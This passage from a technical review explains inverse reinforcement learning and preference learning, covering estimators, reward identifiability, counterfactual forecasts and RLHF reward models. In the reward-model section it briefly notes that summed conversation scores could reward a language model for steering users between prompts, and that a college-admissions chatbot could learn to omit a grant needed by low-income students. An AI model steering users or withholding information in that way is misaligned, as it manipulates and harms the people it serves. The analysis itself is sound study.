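All of these methods return one answer, however few trips the observer has seen. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability for every candidate reward function. The observer begins with a *prior* P(r), the probability of each reward function before seeing any data. The *likelihood* is the probability that an agent with reward r would make the observed choices. Multiplying them gives the *posterior*:

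P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π π_r(a | s), with the product taken over the observed choices.

Suppose the observer considers only three weights for the market, 0, −2 and −4, and initially thinks them equally likely. One of the first ten trips goes through the market, so the likelihoods are about 0.001, 0.038 and 0.015, and the posterior probabilities are 2%, 70% and 28%. Indifference is nearly ruled out, but a strong dislike is still quite possible. After all 100 trips, −2 has more than 99.99% of the probability, but only because the prior excluded every other weight between −4 and 0. With many features, there are too many candidates to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior by a random walk through the space of reward functions.

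Ramachandran and Amir showed that the reward function chosen by Ng and Russell's margin rule has the highest posterior probability under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The rule's penalty on the size of rewards is therefore, in effect, an assumption about what people tend to want.

Bayesian IRL is close to maximum-entropy IRL, but it puts ordinary action values, which assume perfect choices from the next step on, into the softmax formula. Suppose one road runs straight to the destination, another forks into two lanes, and all three routes are equally good. With ordinary values, the courier takes each road half the time and each lane a quarter of the time. In maximum-entropy IRL's soft Bellman equation, the fork adds ln 2 to the value of its road (at temperature 1 and without discounting), so he takes each of the three routes a third of the time. Rawat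 and Rust consider the first result a bias. This is right if the courier has hidden reasons for his choice each morning, because he then gains from having two lanes to choose from. If his variation is plain error, the second lane is worth nothing to him and the half-and-half split is more sensible.

### The nested and two-step estimators

Economists had been fitting the same model since the 1980s, and their main concern was the computation needed to solve the soft Bellman equation repeatedly. John Rust's *nested fixed-point* algorithm has two loops. The outer loop searches for the value of θ with the highest likelihood, and the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation in full for each value tried. The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which in large samples uses the data as efficiently as any estimator can. But the number of operations in a standard inner step grows with the cube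 of the number of states. For 1,000 states, that is around a billion operations per step, and the search may need hundreds of steps.

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a cheaper way in 1993. The agent's future choices appear in the soft Bellman equation, and the nested method works them out from θ. Hotz and Miller read them off the data instead:

1. Estimate from the record how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how the states follow one another.
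2. Assuming that the agent goes on choosing with these frequencies, compute for each state and action the discounted total of every feature still to come. Compute also a correction for the hidden shocks, which depends only on the frequencies.
3. Find the θ for which a softmax over (θ × feature totals + correction) best fits the observed choices.

The second step does not involve θ, so it runs only once. With K features, this means solving K + 1 systems of linear equations in total, whereas the nested method solves new ones for every θ it tries.

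The saving comes with added statistical error, because the frequencies are themselves estimates. Suppose the market road forks further on. Only 12 of the courier's 100 trips reach the fork, and 9 of them turn left. The estimated frequency of a left turn is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.13, and the two-step method carries that error into the value of the market road. If all 12 had turned left, the estimated frequency of a right turn would be zero, its logarithm would be infinite, and the correction would need some smoothing. The nested method avoids this problem because it predicts the choices at the fork from a θ estimated from all 100 trips.

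In 2002, Víctor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira presented a method that uses the two-step estimate of θ to compute better choice frequencies, uses these to estimate θ again, and repeats. They showed that if the process converges, it ends at the estimate that the nested method would give for the same likelihood of choices.

Both estimators return a reward function, but both become impractical when the state has many dimensions. A grid with ten points for each of six variables has a million states. The nested method cannot solve the model on such a grid in reasonable time, and the two-step method would need enough data to estimate the transitions between a million states.

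### When there are too many states to list

For robots and vehicles, whose states are positions, speeds or camera images, researchers replaced the tables with neural networks. Guided Cost Learning, by Chelsea Finn and colleagues (2016), represents the reward function as a network. It keeps the maximum-entropy gradient but estimates the expected counts from sampled trajectories. The samples come from a policy that is not yet optimal, so the method reweights them. It improves that policy by only a few steps before each change to the reward.

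Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in the same year, learns only a policy and does not try to recover the reward. It compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's. A second network, the learner's policy, trains to make them indistinguishable. If the learner begins by splitting trips evenly, the best discriminator gives a market trip a probability of 0.12/(0.12 + 0.50) ≈ 0.19 of being the courier's, and a park trip 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50) ≈ 0.64. The learner gets a higher reward for trips that look like the courier's, so it shifts towards the park. Once it matches the courier's 88–12 split, the discriminator gives every trip a probability of ½ and so holds no information about what the courier likes.

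Adversarial IRL (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) builds a reward into the discriminator. Its score for a transition is

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h absorbs the value of being in one state or another. The discriminator gives exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)) as the probability that a transition is the expert's. When the learner has caught up with the expert this equals ½, so f = ln π(a | s). For the courier that is −2.12 for the market and −0.13 for the park, and the difference is the familiar 1.99. Kang points out that these are the same log-probabilities that Hotz and Miller take from a simple count, so the adversarial game adds no information about the expert. What it can add is the split of f into g and h, and that split is unique (up to a constant) only under strict conditions, such as deterministic transitions and a reward that does not depend on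 the action.

The split is useful when it works. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. The policy from GAIL failed completely, while an ant that retrained on the reward from adversarial IRL developed a new, crawling gait. The strict conditions seldom hold in economic applications, and researchers have to replace them with outside knowledge. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied people who read serial fiction chapter by chapter, and set the reward for quitting to zero. With this reference point, they estimated a reward function over the text of the chapters. They then used it to predict how readers would respond if the publisher charged for the most engaging episodes and gave the weaker ones away.

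IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) fits a network for the action values Q directly, without a discriminator, so that their softmax matches the expert's choices. It then computes the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), which gives a reward for any Q. Adding the same number to all the action values in a state leaves the fit unchanged, so a penalty on large rewards selects among these Qs. The method returns a policy and a reward consistent with it, but the data do not uniquely determine that reward.

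### Learning from a fixed log

Guided Cost Learning, GAIL and adversarial IRL all require running the current policy during learning. This is impossible when the only data available is a record of physicians' past treatments. *Offline* estimators need only such a record.

Zeng and colleagues (2023) first use the log to fit a model of the transitions, then alternate between solving for the best policy in that model and adjusting the reward. A penalty keeps the policy away from situations that the log does not cover. The method returns a reward and a policy, but errors in the transition model affect both.

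Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) estimate reward weights without a transition model. They keep the two-step estimator but learn its feature totals by *temporal differences*, which move the estimated total in each state towards the features collected there plus the discounted estimate for the next state in the log. Kang warns that such updates can diverge. In his example, all rewards are zero, one state leads to a second state, and the second leads only to itself. The approximation forces the second state's value to be twice the first's. If the current estimates are 1 and 2 and the discount factor is 0.99, the update raises the first estimate towards 1.98, which also raises the second, and both keep growing without limit. This happens when nearly all the data come from the first state, although the policy being evaluated spends almost all its time in the second. The mismatch can arise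 in Kang's version of the estimator because it evaluates a policy that the expert did not follow. As Rawat and Rust describe the method, it evaluates the expert's own policy, so the problem is much less of a concern.

GLADIUS, which Kang and two colleagues proposed in 2025, fits Q with one network, as IQ-Learn does, but sets the free number in each state using an *anchor action*, whose reward the observer already knows. Randomness in the next state complicates the fit. In the earlier example, a road leads to a state worth 0 on half of all days and −4 on the others. The correct estimate is −2, but it is off by 2 every day, so its average squared error is 4. This excess depends on the values of the two next states, which the network is also estimating, so minimising the raw error would distort those values by pulling them together. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value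 of the next state, and uses it to subtract the excess. It returns a reward for each action that the log covers. Its proof of convergence assumes that the two networks can represent the true functions, and the accuracy of the inferred rewards depends on how accurately the observer knows the anchor's reward.

The most recent of these estimators avoids alternating between updates to the reward and the policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, first train a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into expert-like actions in many small steps. The network also learns how to change an action, such as a steering angle, slightly to make it more typical of the expert. Under softmax choice, this change is in the direction in which Q increases. The method reconstructs Q from these slopes,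 which determine it only up to a constant for each state, then estimates the constants and computes the reward from the result. On four simulated tasks, including a robot in a kitchen and a hand turning a pen, Chen and colleagues report rewards at least as good as those of the best existing methods. They also report that, in most settings, training took a half to a third as long as with the fastest of those methods.

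### The Google Maps study

Barnes and colleagues (2024) used IRL to model route preferences from Google Maps trips. This is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. The model's reward function captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Solving the soft Bellman equation for every destination at every gradient step would take too much computation on a road network of this size. The team therefore computed softmax choices only for the first stretch of each route and used a faster shortest-path search for the rest. The length of that stretch determines the trade-off between accuracy and computation.

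The 16 to 24% gain in route quality is an increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. This is good evidence that an inferred reward can forecast routes across the world, but it does not test whether the recommendations served travellers with mistaken beliefs about traffic.

### How many demonstrations it takes

Expert demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters how quickly the error falls as their number n grows. For a long time, theoretical guarantees bounded the shortfall of the inferred solution by a multiple of 1/√n, so a guarantee ten times as tight required a hundred times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve this to 1/n for maximum-entropy IRL with linear rewards, so ten times as many are enough. Their bound covers both the squared error in the weights θ and how much more the inferred policy's trajectories diverge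 from the expert's than those of the best policy the features allow do.

In the courier's case, the standard error of his weight θ is 1/√(n × 0.12 × 0.88), which is 0.31 for 100 trips and 0.15 for 400. Four times the data cuts the squared error to a quarter, in line with the rate above. The factor 0.12 × 0.88 is the curvature of the log-likelihood, and its effect on the error explains why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight the squared error by curvature. If the courier crossed the market on only 1 trip in 100, the curvature would be about ten times smaller and the standard error for 100 trips would rise to about 1. The predicted trips would still be accurate despite the uncertain reward, because a courier who almost never takes a road behaves much the same whether he dislikes it by 4 units or by 5.

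The new bounds hold even if no reward in the chosen class explains the expert exactly and the demonstrations do not cover every state, but they require that different weights produce different behaviour. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no estimator can improve on the rate for the weights by more than a logarithmic factor. For random transitions, they leave open whether any method can be both optimal in its use of data and fast to compute. The paper includes no experiments.

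Copying the expert's choices directly can reach the same 1/n rate. Which approach needs fewer demonstrations depends on whether the reward or the policy is easier to describe. The courier's tastes might be described by three weights, for noise, distance and hills, while his policy needs a different instruction for every corner in town. Inferring the reward would then take fewer demonstrations, even if the observer only wants to imitate him.

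## Which rewards the same behaviour leaves possible

An observer who knew the courier's exact policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature would still find many reward functions that produce that policy. Under softmax choice, the set of these reward functions has a simple description, so the observer can work out which conclusions hold for all of them.

### The potential-shaping theorem

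Pick any number h(s) for each state and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced this change, called *potential shaping*, in 1999. The agent gains h when he reaches a state and loses the same amount when he acts there. Over a whole trip these gains and losses cancel, except for the loss at the start, which is the same whatever he does.

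Two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this theorem for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and others later extended their work to games. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the version for agents with an entropy bonus. Both directions of the theorem have short proofs.

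Suppose first that r′ is a shaped version of r, and that r leads to the values Q and V. Try Q − h and V − h as the values for r′. The action value becomes

r′(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)] = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − h(s) = Q(s, a) − h(s).

Lowering every action value in a state by h(s) also lowers their softened maximum by h(s), so the new values solve the soft Bellman equation for r′. That equation has only one solution, so these are the action values for r′. The differences between action values in each state are unchanged, and softmax choice depends only on those differences, so the policy stays the same.

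Now suppose that r and r′ produce the same policy. Softmax choice implies

σ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s),

and the same equation holds for r′ and its values V′. Subtracting one from the other leaves r′ − r = β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s), with h = V − V′. That is potential shaping.

Cao and colleagues explain the size of the family by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has nk numbers. A policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of the states, V. Any V is compatible with the policy, and the two together determine exactly one reward function.

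The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward σ ln π(a | s), the scaled logarithm of the policy. For the courier at temperature 1, this gives the −2.12 and −0.13 that adversarial IRL assigned to the two turns, and nothing afterwards. An observer can write down such a reward for any policy that gives every action some probability, even if the agent chooses at random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the reward describes what the agent wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same fact to prove that plain imitation, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, is equivalent to matching the expert's behaviour by IRL when the candidate rewards are scaled log policies.

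### Swapping the courier's two roads

Suppose that a left turn at home leads to the market and a right turn to the park, that the temperature is 1, and that the courier does not discount. Compare two rewards:

- Reward A gives −3 in the market and −1 in the park, and nothing for the turns.
- Reward B gives −3 for the left turn and −1 for the right turn, and nothing afterwards.

Under A the courier dislikes the places, while under B he dislikes the turns, perhaps because the left turn crosses fast traffic. Under both, a trip through the market totals −3 and a trip through the park totals −1, so he goes through the park with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 88%.

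Setting h to −3 at the market, −1 at the park and 0 at home and at the destination turns A into B. The left turn goes from 0 to 0 + (−3) − 0 = −3, and the right turn from 0 to −1. Crossing the market goes from −3 to −3 + 0 − (−3) = 0, and crossing the park from −1 to 0. (The general proof uses a discount factor below 1 to ensure that the soft Bellman equation has one solution. Here the trip always ends, so one can find the values by working backwards from the destination.)

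Then the town rebuilds the junction so that the left turn leads to the park and the right turn to the market, and the courier knows about the change. If A is his reward, he now turns left on 88% of trips, because he still prefers the park. If B is his reward, he still turns right on 88% of trips, which now takes him through the market. The observer could not have predicted which he would do from any number of trips before the rebuilding, but might have been able to from trips in a second town with a different layout.

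Cao and colleagues connect this problem to a critique that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. People change their decision rules when a government changes the conditions they face, so a forecaster who knows only the old rules can mispredict their behaviour.

### Optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy agents

Skalse and Abate work out the ambiguity for three behavioural models: perfect optimality, the Boltzmann model that Bayesian IRL uses (softmax over ordinary action values), and the maximum-causal-entropy model of the theorem above (softmax over the values from the soft Bellman equation).

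They also let the reward depend on the next state, written R(s, a, s′), which adds a further freedom that they call *S′-redistribution*. It covers any change that keeps the average reward for each state and action the same, including arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen. This explains why the shaped reward and reward B in the courier example stop being equivalent after the swap. If the shaped reward gives −3 for arriving in the market, the courier still gets −3 there when the junction changes, and he behaves as he does under A. Reward B gives −3 for the left turn wherever it leads. The two rewards were equivalent in the old town because the left turn never led to the park.

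| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same | What the policy determines in the observed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The optimal policies, but almost never the full ranking |

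The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models have the same ambiguity because lowering all the action values in a state by h(s) lowers both their maximum and their softened maximum by h(s). The two models can still imply different preferences for the same behaviour. Suppose the courier chooses between the straight road and the forked one from the earlier example, and takes each of the three routes a third of the time. Under a maximum-entropy model the routes are equally good, but under a Boltzmann model the value of the forked road is ln 2 higher than that of the straight one, because he takes it twice as often.

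The optimal model leaves far more rewards possible. An observer can choose new state values freely, give each optimal action exactly the reward that achieves them, and give every other action any reward low enough to keep it suboptimal. If the courier always goes through the park, the market could be worse by 2 units or by 300. If he also never takes a road along the canal, his behaviour does not show whether he prefers it to the market. A softmax courier would sometimes take each of these routes, and an observer could rank them by how often he did. Some variation in behaviour therefore helps the observer, provided the observer models it correctly. Skalse and Abate's result for the optimal model also assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes. If the agent always breaks ties the same way, the observer cannot determine even the full set of optimal policies.

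The ambiguity of the two softmax models is harmless if the inferred reward is used only in the observed environment, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies there in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this guarantee no longer holds if the transition probabilities change at all. The inferred reward can then have different optimal policies from the true one, and can be as far from it as their measure of distance between rewards allows. They prove the same for a change in the discount factor, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

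A tiny change in the environment can do this much damage because the candidate rewards can be extreme. Suppose that the market road jams on half of all days, and that a candidate reward gives +1,000 for a jam and −1,000 for a clear road. These average to zero, so the candidate fits as well as a reward that ignores jams. If the road starts to jam on 51% of days, the average rises to +20, enough to send the courier there on practically every trip. The theorems allow for such rewards because they assume nothing about what people are likely to want. If the observer can rule out jam rewards beyond ±10, the same change shifts the average by at most 0.2.

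### Fixing one reward in each state

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action of known reward in each state, such as quitting in the study of serial fiction. Magnac and Thesmar showed that one anchor per state is enough to determine all the other rewards. Kang gives the proof for anchors of zero, and it works in the same way for any known value:

1. Write a* for the anchor action in state s. Softmax choice gives V(s) = Q(s, a*) − σ ln π(a* | s).
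2. Writing out Q gives V(s) = r(s, a*) − σ ln π(a* | s) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′). Everything here except V is known, and the equation has exactly one solution.
3. With V known, every other reward follows from r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An observer of the courier might anchor the reward by setting the right turn to zero. The market and the park offer only one action each, carrying on, so the observer must fix those rewards too and again picks zero. The market and the park are then worth 0, home is worth −ln 0.88 = 0.13, and the left turn gets a reward of ln 0.12 + 0.13 = −1.99. This attributes the whole difference between the roads to the left turn. The anchored reward fits the old trips perfectly whether the courier dislikes the left turn or the market, but the forecast for the rebuilt junction depends on which he dislikes. If he dislikes the turn, as under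 reward B, the forecast is right, and the missing −1 on the right turn doesn't affect it because only the difference between the turns matters. If he dislikes the market, the forecast is badly wrong.

Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That holds for behaviour in the observed environment, but a false anchor can distort forecasts of a new policy, as Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*.

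In one numerical example, simulated firms decide whether to enter a market, stay or leave. A firm pays an entry cost, then a fixed cost in each period, and collects a scrap value when it closes. The firms' choices alone do not determine all three values, so researchers usually set one to zero, although they rarely have data to check this assumption. If they wrongly set the fixed cost to zero, staying in business looks more profitable than it is. The estimated entry cost and scrap value then have to be too high as well, or the model would predict more entry and less exit than the data show. The estimated model fits the firms' choices exactly, but its predictions are wrong when the government subsidises a percentage of the entry cost. Because the estimated entry cost is too high, the model overstates the subsidy and therefore exaggerates both the turnover of firms and the effect on welfare.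 It even predicts that firms can profit by entering and leaving repeatedly. Setting the scrap value to zero instead makes the estimated entry cost too low, sometimes negative, and the predicted effects of the subsidy can then go in the wrong direction.

### Restricting the class of rewards

An observer can also narrow the family by allowing only rewards of a certain form. With the single feature "market", for example, the courier's 100 trips determined one weight. But if the observer uses two features, "turning towards the market" and "being in the market", then without discounting the trips determine only the sum of the two weights, so −2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and −2. This makes the log-likelihood flat in one direction, however much data there is. The guarantee that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove does not cover such a direction.

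A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. This excludes reward B, which depends on which turn the courier takes. Kang gives the condition for such a reward to be unique up to a constant: potential shaping by any non-constant h must make the reward depend on the action. The courier's town does not quite meet this condition, because adding the same amount to the rewards at the market and the park does not change what he does. The restriction still fixes the difference between the two rewards at 2 units, which is all the observer needs to predict his choices at the rebuilt junction.

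As with an anchor, the forecast is reliable only if the assumption is correct. The courier's trips cannot show that the assumption is false, because a reward assigned to the two places can reproduce any split between the roads. In larger environments, a restriction may fit the observed behaviour badly, and the observer can then see that something is wrong. Evidence from outside the record, such as a courier's statement that he hates left turns, can also help.

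### Estimating the whole feasible set

Instead of choosing one reward, an observer can report all the rewards that fit. Under softmax choice this feasible set consists of

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

for every possible V, so estimating the set comes down to estimating the policy and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate credit Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues (2023) with extending the results of Cao and colleagues to environments with constraints and to bonuses other than entropy, and with analysing how much data the problem requires.

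For a given V, the error in a reward calculated from the formula comes from the estimated policy and the estimated transitions. Both errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. After 100 trips, the standard error of ln π is 0.04 for the courier's park turn but 0.27 for his market turn, because he took the market turn only 12 times. Reducing the market turn's standard error to 0.1 takes about 730 trips in total.

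Errors in the transitions can have a larger effect on the inferred reward. If a road jams on about half of all days, 100 observations give the jam probability a standard error of 0.05. When a jammed road and a clear one differ in value by 20 units, an error of that size shifts the inferred reward by 1 unit. Reducing the shift to 0.1 units takes 10,000 observations of that one road. Without some cap on V the error has no upper limit, so a guarantee that holds for every reward in the set has to limit the size of those rewards. The observer also has to cover every action in every state, which means 3,000 cases in a town with 1,000 corners and three turns at each.

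Using the whole feasible set avoids an arbitrary choice among rewards, but the set is infinite, so an observer cannot plan directly with it, for example to organise a delivery round. The observer must either choose one reward or find conclusions that hold for every reward in the set.

### Forecasts on which all the rewards agree

Some forecasts are the same for every reward in the family, so an observer can make them without knowing which reward is the right one. The table shows the share of trips that go through the park under each of the courier's two rewards.

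| Change | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88% | 88% |
| A toll worth 1 unit on the turn towards the market | 95% | 95% |
| A new junction that halves the rewards for turning | 88% | 73% |
| The two turns swap destinations | 88% | 12% |

The toll adds the same known amount to both rewards, so they still differ by the same potential shaping and produce the same policy. They also produce the same policy after a road is closed, because the proof of the theorem holds for any set of available actions. Halving the rewards for turning changes only part of the shaping term, so the shaping rewards no longer cancel. The swap changes the transition probabilities that the shaping term was built for.

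Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out conditions of this kind for almost any change to the model. The forecast is unique if the change adds known amounts to the payoffs or removes an action, with some extra conditions if removing the action also removes states. It is generally not unique if the transition probabilities change, or if one group of people is given the payoffs of another, except in special cases. For many other changes, whether the forecast is unique depends on the transition probabilities, so a researcher can check this from data before estimating any payoffs. Restrictions on the form of the payoffs make more forecasts unique, including many about markets that become more volatile, but only if those restrictions are true.

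Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that an observer may be able to predict what people will do after a change but not whether they will be better off. Suppose the courier's trips become twice as long, which doubles the reward in each place. If the original rewards are −3 in the market and −1 in the park, he goes through the park on 98% of trips after the change and is worse off by about 1.1 units. If they are 0 in the market and +2 in the park, his behaviour is the same as in the first case, both before and after the change, but he gains about 1.9 units.

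The same paper tests the approach on American farmland. In an earlier study, Paul Scott had modelled how owners decide whether to plant crops on a field, setting some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on the resale prices of farmland, which they treat as a measure of what a field is worth to its owner, and found that those zeros did not fit. The false zeros did not change the forecast of how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in the returns from crops. But the two versions of the model predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, in some cases in opposite directions. The test depends on further assumptions about how land markets work, but it shows that a model with false rewards can still make some correct forecasts.

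*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives statistical methods for estimating such forecasts directly. The methods use a pseudo-reward, a stand-in for the true reward such as the log policy. They can estimate, for instance, how people would behave if some actions were no longer available. Estimating quantities that depend on the true reward, such as the engine replacement cost in a well-known model of bus maintenance, still requires an anchor or a similar assumption.

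When the rewards in the family imply different answers, the observer can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the narrowest bounds that the data and assumptions allow in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. For a single number, such as the average effect of a policy on welfare, the bounds form an interval. Suppose the observer assumes only that the courier finds neither the left turn nor the market more attractive than its alternative. The 2-unit gap can then come from the turn, the place or any mixture of the two, and the share of park trips after the swap lies between 12% and 88%. If the observer also has reason to believe the places account for at least half of the gap, the range narrows to 50–88%.

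## Learning preferences from choices between options

If an observer cannot tell from the courier's trips whether he dislikes the left turn or the market, the observer can ask him whether he would rather turn left towards the park or right towards the market. A choice between two options is the simplest behaviour to learn from. It involves one state and two actions, and nothing happens afterwards, so the value of each action is its reward. The observer needs no transition probabilities or discount factor.

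### The Bradley-Terry model

Write u(a) for the utility of option a. With two options and a temperature of 1, softmax choice becomes

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(a) − u(b)])).

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in utility. It equals ½ when the options are equally good and approaches 1 as a pulls ahead. To fit the utilities, the observer minimises

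loss = −Σ ln logistic(u(chosen) − u(rejected)), with the sum taken over all comparisons.

Let p be the share of choices between a and b that go to a, and let d be the fitted gap u(a) − u(b). The slope of the average loss with respect to d is logistic(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted share equals the observed share, at d = ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the courier picks the park over the market in 88 of 100 answers, the fitted gap is about 2, as it was for his trips.

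Like the courier's trips, the answers reveal only differences in utility, but these differences must be consistent with each other. Suppose the courier also picks a canal road over the market in 75 answers out of 100. The canal's utility is then 1.1 above the market's and 0.9 below the park's, so he should pick the park over the canal about 71% of the time. If he doesn't, no set of utilities fits all three pairs. Comparisons among three or more options can therefore refute the model, while his split between two roads could not.

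### Reward models

Training a language model uses the same loss. An annotator reads a prompt x and two replies and picks the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, gives each reply y a score r(x, y), and training minimises −ln logistic(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies with high scores. Developers used this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models.

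Annotators compare replies to the same prompt, so adding the same bonus to the score of every reply to that prompt would not change the loss. The data can show which of two answers about tax is better, but not whether a good answer about tax is worth more than a good answer about gardening. This is harmless as long as training treats each reply as a separate choice. If a developer added up the scores over a conversation, the arbitrary bonuses would reward the language model for steering users towards some prompts and away from others.

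### What the chooser is judging

Annotators often compare short clips of behaviour, called segments. The usual loss assumes that they judge a segment by its *partial return*, the total reward collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge its *regret* instead, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

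regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the segment, and V* and Q* are the values under perfectly optimal behaviour.

Suppose the courier loses 1 unit for every block he drives. One segment shows him driving two blocks towards his destination, and another shows him driving two blocks away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because he drives two unnecessary blocks and then has to drive two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of annotators prefer the first segment.

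Partial return also leaves more ambiguity. If the reward per block rises from −1 to +1, all segments of the same length gain the same amount, so comparisons between them don't change. But a courier who earns 1 unit per block does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes do not.

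To test whether partial return or regret describes people's preferences better, the researchers recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars of game money, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects remained. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.69 for coin-tossing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer the subject chose. Regret describes people better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

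The difference between the models mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 preferences or more, rewards fitted under either model led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model's rewards did so more often. These results slightly overstate how well the partial return model performs, because the team collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model did worse than driving at random.

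Most software assumes that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret instead, the program learns the *advantage*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as a reward. In the original environment, an exact advantage leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with h = V*.

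It can still give wrong forecasts in a new environment. For the courier, it assigns the whole 2-unit gap to the left turn, as the anchored reward did. If he dislikes the market and the two turns swap destinations, it therefore makes the same wrong forecast.

Errors in the learned advantage cause problems even without such a change. If the scores around some loop add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that maximises its total score repeats a loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent ends the task as soon as it can, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials on 90 small grids, comparing an agent that maximises total score with one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 trials, and the sign of the highest loop total predicted which agent did better in 73 of them. They conclude that the mistake is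 "not ruinous" on average but often adds an arbitrary bias towards ending a task or prolonging it.

Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem because it treats each reply as a separate choice, so it takes the highest-scoring reply whether the score is a reward or an advantage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to reduce the mismatch by getting people to choose the way the preference model assumes.

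### Pooled choosers

A reward model usually learns from many annotators at once, and they may want different things. Suppose 60% of people value option A at 1 and option B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone chooses without error, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of A. But the mean utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 for B. The fit would be the same if the minority valued B at 1,000, or if everyone had the same slight preference for A and often chose at random.

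Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, the day of the week, or the instructions the annotator had. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

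They prove that, when every pair is equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. As with a single pair, the best-fitting scores predict an average win rate for each option that matches its observed average, apart from a small correction for the penalty that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the two rankings agree.

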